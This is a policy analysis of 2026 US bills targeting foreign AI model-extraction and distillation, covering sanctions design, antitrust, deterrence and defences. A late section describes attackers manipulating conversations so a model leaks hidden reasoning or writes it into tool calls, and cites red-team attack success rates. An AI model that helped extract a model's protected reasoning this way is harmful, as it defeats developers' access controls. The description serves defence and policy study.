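Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 a week later. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a tougher bill, the Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act of 2026 (S. 5252).

The two bills share much of their text. Officials would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" and which had supplied fraudulent accounts. They would report to Congress within 210 days and update the report annually for three years. They would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and set up a confidential channel for developers to report campaigns to the Commerce Department. The bills differ mainly in what happens to the companies officials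 identify.

| | House bill, as introduced | BLADE Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the assessment | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Entity List | The committee must vote on whether to list a company | Commerce must list it |
| Attacks that lead to a vote or listing | Those after the first assessment | All those officials identify |
| Companies at least half owned by an attacker | Included in the vote | Commerce must list them |
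| Freezing property | The president may do it | The president must do it |
| How the president can avoid acting | By not using the power | By certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest, and explaining why |

The House bill's limit on which attacks count makes its listing clause weak. The assessment is due by day 180 and the vote by day 210, so if officials took all the time allowed, the first vote would cover about a month of new attacks. None of the attacks Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would require a vote. Huizenga may have intended this as a last chance for labs to stop, but the president could freeze a lab's property over older attacks, which is a harsher penalty than listing. Commerce could still list a lab for past campaigns under its existing powers.

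The BLADE Act has a different weakness. It sets a deadline for Commerce to make listings but none for the president to freeze property. It also tells the president to act "pursuant to" IEEPA without waiving the requirement to declare an emergency first, which Congress has waived in some other sanctions laws. A reluctant president could argue that the duty to act begins only after an emergency is declared, and that declaring one is the president's choice.

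The BLADE Act also doesn't set out how a lab could get its penalties lifted. The public list covers attacks in the past year, so a lab that stopped its attacks could expect to drop off it. There is no similar rule for the Entity List or the freeze, so the lab would have to hope for a waiver.

The assessment might be useful even if no penalties followed. Just Security points out that the government does not normally publish its evidence for listings and sanctions, and that the public case against the labs has rested largely on disclosures by their American competitors. It predicts that an official assessment would show how much each lab relies on distillation. Neither bill expressly requires that finding, although officials would have to assess the attacks' economic and security consequences. Officials could not include a developer's confidential information in the public list without the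 developer's permission, so the list might name a lab but include little of the evidence.

### Three tests of the definition

Under both bills, extracting a closed model's capabilities by evading access controls, using false credentials or breaking a no-training clause is an attack if the purpose is to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. Officials may infer that purpose from the volume and timing of the requests, the skills they target, and the use of coordinated accounts.

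The lab in the reseller example easily meets this definition. The reseller's status is less certain, although the bills have a separate term for businesses like it, "fraudulent account network provider". The assessment covers such a provider only if it is based in a country of concern, has a parent company there, works under the direction of a company there, or carries out attacks itself. An independent reseller in Singapore could say that it only sold access and had no interest in what its customers trained. The government would answer that the reseller took part in the attack by forwarding the prompts. Congress could avoid this argument by covering any foreign business that knowingly supplies the accounts.

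Suppose a software company in Berlin buys access to Claude under its own name, saves 5,000 answers and trains a small competing model on them. Because this breaks Anthropic's terms, it counts as a model extraction attack. Both bills cover any foreign company that carries out such an attack, even one in an allied country, and neither sets a minimum size. If officials identified the company, the BLADE Act would require Commerce to list it and the president to freeze its property, unless the president issued a waiver. An American start-up that did the same would risk a closed account and perhaps a lawsuit. Because the definition of an attack depends on the terms of service, developers' lawyers could also expand or shrink a federal sanctions law by rewriting those terms.

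For an academic, the outcome depends on the developer's terms and the researcher's location. Suppose a researcher in Toronto trains a model on 1,000 answers to study how distillation works. If the developer forbids only competing models, the researcher has probably broken no rule, and both bills exclude training that the terms allow. A researcher in Shanghai who used a virtual private network (VPN) to run the same experiment on a model not offered in China would have evaded a geographic restriction and carried out an attack. The bills' exception for services that help people reach the internet for free expression protects the VPN company, not the researcher.

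Neither bill limits how far back officials can look when identifying attacks. The university team that built 10,750 training examples with OpenAI's models in 2024 could therefore appear in the assessment if it had evaded OpenAI's restrictions.

Maldonado's proposed definition, which requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, would solve most of these problems. It would still cover the lab in the reseller example, but not the Berlin company, and probably not a researcher with a single account. The change matters more for the BLADE Act than for the House bill, because officials could decline to punish a minor case under the House bill. The trade-secret amendment that IAPS wants would not narrow the definition and could make the Berlin company's position worse.

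Just Security reports that industry groups worry instead about the burden the House bill would place on cloud companies, which would have to screen customers for links to listed labs and their affiliates. Careful licensing and time to end existing contracts would reduce that burden but not remove it.

The definitions also differ in one word that could decide whether they cover weight theft. The House text uses "querying", which does not describe copying a file. The Senate text uses "extraction", which might cover an intruder who gets past technical controls and copies the weights. A company that runs the stolen model unchanged could argue that it has not trained or improved "another" model, although the word "replicate" would weaken that argument. The 2022 Act on trade-secret theft is still the better law for that case.

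### Whether sanctions should be automatic

Just Security prefers the House bill's approach, and defends the April memorandum's vague wording, because a president who has not committed to a penalty can bargain over whether to impose it. A president with discretion can also choose not to penalize the Berlin company, or withhold penalties when China is threatening to stop rare-earth exports.

The same discretion lets a president do nothing. The House bill would require a committee vote on listings, but that requirement would not have changed the outcome for DeepSeek. According to Reuters, the committee had already approved listing the company when the administration shelved the decision. The labs may also stop taking a threat seriously if it goes unused for months.

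Automatic sanctions can help in negotiations. American officials could tell Moonshot that Congress required the sanctions and that only a real change in conduct would justify a waiver. The BLADE Act would allow this, since the president could waive either penalty before it took effect. The main difference from the House bill is that a president who wanted to spare a lab would have to sign a certification and defend it to Congress, rather than simply doing nothing.

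But presidents have often delayed sanctions that Congress made mandatory. In 2017 Congress required sanctions on those who made significant arms deals with Russia. Turkey received a Russian air-defence system in July 2019, yet the Trump administration did not sanction its arms-buying agency until December 2020, when Congress was about to set a 30-day deadline. The 2022 Act on trade-secret theft also required sanctions, but it went unused for three years.

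The BLADE Act's penalties could be delayed in the same way, because they apply only to companies that officials identify. An administration worried about China could finish the assessment late or name few companies. Automatic penalties might make this more likely, because naming a lab would commit the government to freezing its property. If a listing were overdue, a developer might ask a court to order Commerce to act, but the law that allows such suits against agencies does not cover the president.

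The record so far suggests that shelving is the greater danger. Officials have had legal powers to punish the labs throughout 2026 and appear to have used none of them over distillation. Congress could respond without making every penalty automatic, by requiring officials to publish the assessment, decide on each named lab by a fixed date and give written reasons for taking no action. The BLADE Act's system of penalties and waivers would come close to this if the bill had a narrower definition and a clear way for labs to earn removal. As introduced, it combines automatic penalties with a definition that covers too many people.

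### Sharing information between developers

Developers could make distillation harder without waiting for sanctions. They can already warn each other about resellers through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but in April doubts about antitrust law were limiting what they shared.

According to Just Security, a court would probably accept a narrow exchange of security information. Judges assess most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. But the outcome depends on the facts of each case, and cautious company lawyers tend to advise against taking the risk.

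The risk grows when developers agree on a common response. If OpenAI tells Anthropic which payment cards a reseller used, and Anthropic checks its own records and decides for itself which accounts to close, it is hard to see who is harmed. But if the two companies agree to refuse a particular reseller or to hide their models' reasoning, a customer could accuse them of a boycott or of jointly making their products worse.

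In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress went further than the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement and gave companies legal protection when they exchanged information about computer security threats. That protection does not clearly extend to distillation, because the act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service. It covers the theft of passwords much more clearly than it covers a customer who pays under a real name and trains a model on the answers. The act is temporary and is due to expire on 30 September 2026.

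Neither model-theft bill would give developers antitrust protection when they talk to each other. Each would only create a channel from developers to the Commerce Department. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to deal with antitrust separately. A broad exemption would be risky, since a few companies sell most of the leading American models and could use it to coordinate on prices or terms. An exemption limited to sharing technical signs of fraud would give developers most of what they need to catch resellers.

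Members of both parties proposed a milder form of help in October. Their bill would have the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence. A sponsor quoted in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) said that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

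Companies usually follow NIST guidance voluntarily, so the bill would put no direct pressure on a lab in China. It could still help smaller developers that can't afford a team of investigators. A developer could also cite its compliance with the guidance in court as evidence that it had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Both model-theft bills already require Commerce to publish best practices within 210 days, so Congress would not need all three bills.

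### Where the bills stand

None of these bills had become law by 9 December 2026. The BLADE Act does not appear to have moved beyond introduction in the Senate.

Huizenga tried to speed up his bill by attaching it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In June he offered *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which has nearly the same text but puts the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment instead of the State Department. That would put the investigation, the public list and the export listings under one department. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had based on the House bill and the committee's own version.

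*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the negotiated bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require companies to track the chips they sell, and press allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. The bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and direct Commerce to require licences for remote access to AI chips. The licence provision would remove much of the doubt about whether Commerce had the power to issue its November rule on rented computing.

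Shepardson and Freifeld do not mention distillation or either model-theft bill. That is only weak evidence that negotiators left the bills out, because the text is more than 4,000 pages long and a news report covers only a few provisions. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and is a sponsor of the BLADE Act, was the last lawmaker whose approval the chip measures needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave it on 3 December, clearing three bills for the defence package. The BLADE Act was not one of them, which is another hint that it was left out.

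The House could vote on the defence bill within days of its release. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. If the model-theft provisions are not in the defence bill, their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

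## Judging whether a measure changed anything

Both model-theft bills would make officials update their assessment every year for three years, so officials would have to judge whether any penalties were working. That would be hard because the labs hide their collecting, and because chip limits, better defences and ordinary engineering problems can all slow a lab at the same time.

### Four signs of success

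The signs of success an official might look for can all appear when little has improved: fewer distillation campaigns, a higher cost for each collected answer, slower releases of Chinese models, or a promise to stop distilling.

Developers can count only the campaigns they find. If Anthropic reports half as many next year, the labs behind them may have run fewer or hidden more. Counts of closed accounts are also hard to interpret. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the company was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 puts OpenAI's figure at thousands to tens of thousands a week (2026, *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战*). Anthropic may have faced far more false accounts, searched harder or counted differently.

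The public figures also arrive late. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign that the company traced back to the first week of July. If the Treasury sanctioned a reseller today, outsiders might not see any effect in such reports until spring.

A distillation campaign can also move to another company's models. Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy, according to a Reuters report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Anthropic would record that as a success, even though Moonshot was still distilling other companies' models. A lab can also stop sending prompts and buy other people's conversations with a model instead. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over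 sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to block than direct attacks.

The price of an answer is harder for a lab to disguise, because resellers advertise it. CNAS found one Claude reseller with more than 50,000 transactions on Chinese shopping platforms and another that lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses. If prices jump after a penalty, the penalty has probably made access harder. But prices also rise when more programmers want Claude or when Anthropic charges more, and a well-funded lab may pay the higher price anyway.

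Release dates are easy to observe, but too many things affect them to show whether a measure worked. Moonshot's expected delays, for instance, depend on how much foreign computing power it loses. Promises are the hardest sign to check. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two presidents made this agreement in September, but a channel for talks doesn't commit any lab to close its false accounts.

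Officials would learn more by reading these signs together. If detected campaigns and reseller prices both fell, demand for illicit access would probably have dropped. If detected campaigns fell while prices rose, the labs would more likely be paying for better concealment. Officials should also record traffic at all the large developers and cloud companies before announcing a penalty, and then compare the penalised lab with labs they did not penalise.

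### How large a penalty has to be

A lab that cares only about money will stop distilling when the expected penalty exceeds what distillation saves. A worked example can treat the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February as if a single lab had collected them all.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Text collected | 400 billion tokens | Top of the estimate CNAS cites |
| Price | $25 per million tokens | Anthropic's list price for its Opus models' output in early 2026 |
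| Cost of the answers | $10 million | 400,000 million-token units at $25 |
| Cost of developing the model alone | $300 million | Assumption, in line with CNAS's "hundreds of millions" for a training run |
| Share that distillation saves | 20% | Assumption, with little evidence behind it |
| Net saving | $50 million | $60 million saved, less $10 million for answers |

The estimated cost of the answers is probably too high, since prompts are cheaper than output and some requests went to cheaper models. At the low end of the token estimate and $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $2.25 million. Either amount is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

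The saving is much less certain. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, the researcher who made the token estimate, calls the benefits "very jagged". A lab that has no training method of its own for a skill can gain a lot from a little data, while other uses bring much less. The net saving would be $5 million if distillation saved 5% of the development cost, and $140 million if it saved half.

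What should deter the lab is the extra risk that it runs by continuing. The calculation is:

(chance of a penalty if it continues − chance of a penalty if it stops) × size of the penalty > net saving

With a net saving of $50 million, the penalty must exceed these amounts:

| Chance if it continues | Chance if it stops | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | $56 million |
| 50% | 0% | $100 million |
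| 10% | 0% | $500 million |
| 60% | 50% | $500 million |

The last two rows give the same result. A lab that expects Washington to punish it half the time whatever it does is as hard to deter as one that expects to escape punishment nine times out of ten. Officials can therefore deter a lab more easily by credibly promising not to punish it if it stops stealing models. So far, the United States has not made punishment likely or given labs a clear way to avoid it.

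A company with foreign customers and investors could face a penalty of $500 million, about what Zhipu raised when it sold shares in Hong Kong. But nobody can fine a lab in China directly, so the loss would have to come from cancelled contracts, more expensive chips or frozen money. A lab with little business or money abroad might never lose that much.

Time may matter more to the lab than money. Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, implying that distillation gained Chinese labs at least half a year. He gave no method in the remarks Seth quotes, and he was arguing for tighter export controls. If releasing a model six months earlier brought in another $100 million, the lab's total gain would be $150 million, and a penalty with a 10% chance of being imposed would have to exceed $1.5 billion to outweigh it.

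Better defences raise the cost of distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives "early evidence" that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less data. If the same money bought a tenth as many answers, the lab in the example would have to spend $100 million to save $60 million, and would lose money even if no government punished it.

That result depends on the lab needing all those answers from Claude. The lab might need far fewer than it collected, or find Google's answers nearly as good. Anthropic also measured the amount of data harvested, not the price of each answer. Part of the fall could reflect labs moving to other models.

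### The 2014 charges and the 2015 agreement

The closest precedent is the US response to Chinese hackers who stole American companies' secrets for commercial use. In May 2014 the Justice Department announced charges against five officers of a Chinese military unit for breaking into Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other organisations. China denied the accusation and suspended its part in a joint working group on cyber issues.

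After newspapers reported in late August 2015 that President Obama was preparing sanctions, Beijing sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks shortly before President Xi's visit. The two presidents then promised that their governments would not knowingly support hacking for commercial gain.

In June 2016, the security company FireEye published the best-known measurement of what followed. It reviewed 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it linked to China, and reported that the number of break-ins had dropped by about 90% in two years, starting around the time of the 2014 charges.

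FireEye credited other causes as well as American pressure. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hacking units under tighter central control. His campaign against corruption also made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for private clients. Security companies had publicly exposed several groups, which gave the rest a reason to change their methods. FireEye also thought the remaining attacks were more focused. Some of the apparent fall may have come from hackers hiding their attacks better, a problem that also affects counts of distillation campaigns.

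The agreement did not end the hacking. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts against seven American technology and drug companies in the first three weeks. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that run other businesses' computer systems. According to the indictment, that campaign had begun around 2014, so it continued through the years when hacking seemed to have declined. Some of the work had probably passed from the military to more careful intelligence officers.

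The threat of sanctions seems to have led Beijing to make the promise, given how quickly it acted once the threat became public. The threat's effect on the hacking is much less certain, since the hacking was already declining. At best, the charges, the threat and Xi's own reforms together reduced commercial hacking for two or three years.

This precedent fits weight theft better than distillation. If Chinese intelligence officers copied an unreleased model's weights for a Chinese company, that would plainly break the 2015 promise. A private lab that buys Claude's answers through a reseller would not break it unless Beijing knowingly supported the lab and both governments agreed that distillation was theft.

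### What research on the Entity List has found

Economists have studied Entity List additions more systematically, but mostly for their economic effects. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers had been listed with similar companies that had no such customers. The affected suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that Commerce had not listed, and generally did not replace them with customers elsewhere. Their share prices fell by about 2.5% around the announcements, which reduced their total market value by about $130 billion.

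Suppliers evidently obey the listings and often go further than the law requires, so a listed lab could lose some suppliers that were still legally free to deal with it. The study measured lost trade but did not measure whether the listed companies stopped doing what they had been listed for. The economists also point to signs that China responded by supporting its own technology and buying from other countries.

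Measuring the effect on the listed Chinese companies is harder. Commerce tends to choose companies that are already advanced or growing quickly, so comparing them with ordinary companies is misleading. Researchers often count patents, but Beijing may subsidise a company because the United States has listed it, and the company may then file more patents while its products get worse. Fujian Jinhua and Zhipu also fared differently after they were listed, so an average effect may not hold for any one lab.

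### How China can retaliate

On 13 April 2026 Premier Li Qiang signed regulations against what China considers the improper use of foreign laws outside the countries that made them. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* includes a translation. The regulations work in stages:

- Chinese legal officials decide whether a foreign measure is improper, partly by asking whether the conduct it covers has an "appropriate connection" with the foreign country.
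- Once they announce that it is, nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption.
- As under the older Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, the government can freeze assets and forbid business in China, and Chinese companies can sue those who comply with the measure. The government can also cut foreigners who take part off from Chinese data.

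Suppose the Treasury threatened a Malaysian data centre with sanctions for serving a Chinese lab, and the data centre ended the contract. If China had declared the American measure improper, the lab could sue the data centre's owner in a Chinese court, and Beijing could stop the owner from buying Chinese equipment. The owner would have to choose between American chips and its business in China. An American cloud company with no business or assets in China would face much less risk.

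China's legal objection is also stronger in the Malaysian case, because a Malaysian company that rents computers to a Chinese one is connected to the United States mainly through the chips. A distilling lab has a stronger connection, since it sends its prompts to an American company.

In July, China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" if the United States sanctioned companies over distillation, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). In September, it threatened "resolute countermeasures" against any action to suppress Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

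The United States has since risked provoking Beijing, though not by penalising a leading lab for distillation. In October it sanctioned Linwei Ding's company and ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The ministry opposed the order in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). China nevertheless extended its pause on rare-earth export controls in November (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). Beijing may tolerate such measures more readily than a freeze on Moonshot's or Alibaba's property.

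The trade talks give both sides a reason to wait. At their September summit, the two governments agreed to an AI dialogue and to tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to Reuters' *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). Open Magazine's *US-China Extend Trade Truce* reports that their truce now lasts until 10 January 2027. If the Treasury sanctioned DeepSeek in December, negotiators would have only weeks to keep the dispute from ending the truce.

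A shortage of rare earths could easily cost American manufacturers more than the $50 million the lab saves in the worked example. A president who compared only those two amounts would do nothing. The case for acting depends on harms that are larger but harder to price, such as a shorter American lead or better AI for the Chinese military. The labs can make the same comparison, and the more Washington seems to fear retaliation, the less they will expect a penalty.

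### Abilities that have already spread

Even a penalty that made one lab stop would not take back the weights it had already published. Just Security cites a study by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology that found abilities taken by a few Chinese labs were reaching others through open weights and published methods. Labs that benefit only this way may have done nothing the US government could punish.

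How much this matters depends on which ability was copied. A published model's commercial value fades as better ones appear, so an American developer loses less to it each month. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers stays dangerous after it is outdated, at least until the hospital fixes the weaknesses it can exploit. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled leading American models' cyber capabilities, and a sanction imposed after the resulting model's release would come too late to contain those capabilities.

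Officials should therefore judge a measure partly by when it takes effect. Blocking a reseller while a lab is still collecting answers can prevent some of the spread, but an asset freeze imposed a year after publication can only discourage the next campaign.

### What developers can do themselves

Much of the recent technical work aims to protect a model's hidden reasoning. In the campaign OpenAI disclosed in September, the operators manipulated conversations so that the model would reproduce reasoning it was supposed to keep hidden. They did not break its encryption or get into a database.

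O'Shei (2026) explains in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI now links that reasoning to the exact conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it, so the customer can't ask the model to explain its old reasoning in a new context. Other software checks the instructions the model sends to outside tools, because an attacker might try to make the model write its reasoning there. Anthropic has similarly restricted customers from changing a conversation's history, according to Zhou.

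In OpenAI's own tests, attacks meant to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. 新智元 reports that OpenAI used six AI models to mount attacks in its testing. The lower rate is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried, but a lab with a strong financial motive will invent others.

A model's reasoning is worth protecting because it is especially useful for training other models. OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on a teacher model's exact reasoning and others on the summaries and answers that customers normally see. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

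But a lab can use an American model without seeing its reasoning. Lambert thinks that in most distillation, a lab uses a model to process and refine data it already has, which it could do with many companies' models. Hiding the reasoning also does little to stop a lab from using Claude to grade its own model's work. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's result as a fall in "reasoning tokens", so the 90% to 99% figure may not apply to these other uses.

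O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. If an agent is about to delete the wrong files, its reasoning is often the first sign, and a customer who can't see it may notice only afterwards. Developers could show more of the reasoning to customers whose identity they have checked, though a reseller would then try to pass the check.

Unlike sanctions, defences let a developer block a suspicious request without proving who sent it or asking another government for help. But a lab trying to copy a model needs only one good source, and Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta suggests that the least protected leading model matters more than the best protected one. CNAS proposes that developers share hashes, short codes calculated from suspicious prompts, so that each can recognise another's attackers without reading that developer's customer messages.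 Social media companies have long used a similar system to find copies of terrorist videos.

### What other governments can add

Foreign governments can apply their own law to companies and servers on their territory, which the United States cannot do. If the reseller in the standing example is based in Singapore, Singapore's police can search its office and question its owner without acting extraterritorially. CNAS recommends that American diplomats press such governments to enforce their laws against fraud and unauthorised computer access, and offer them technical help.

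The host government has to see some benefit in helping. An AI reseller may not be breaking any local rule that the police consider urgent, and the victim is a rich American company. Hong Kong's authorities are even less likely to help against companies that serve mainland labs. Singapore's government might care more about its reputation as a safe place for data centres, especially now that American chip exports to the country need a licence.

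European governments are also becoming more important because, according to Constantin, Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe. The American chip rule covers European data centres above its threshold, but local officials could find out much more easily than American ones who was using the machines. But since 1996 the European Union has had a law against certain American sanctions that apply abroad, so its governments would probably rather act against fraud under European law than enforce an American blacklist.

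The effect of this cooperation would be unusually easy to measure. CNAS found clusters of reseller software in Hong Kong and Singapore by scanning the public internet, and anyone could repeat the scan after a police operation. If the servers disappeared from Singapore but reappeared in another country within a month, the operation would have moved the business without shrinking it.
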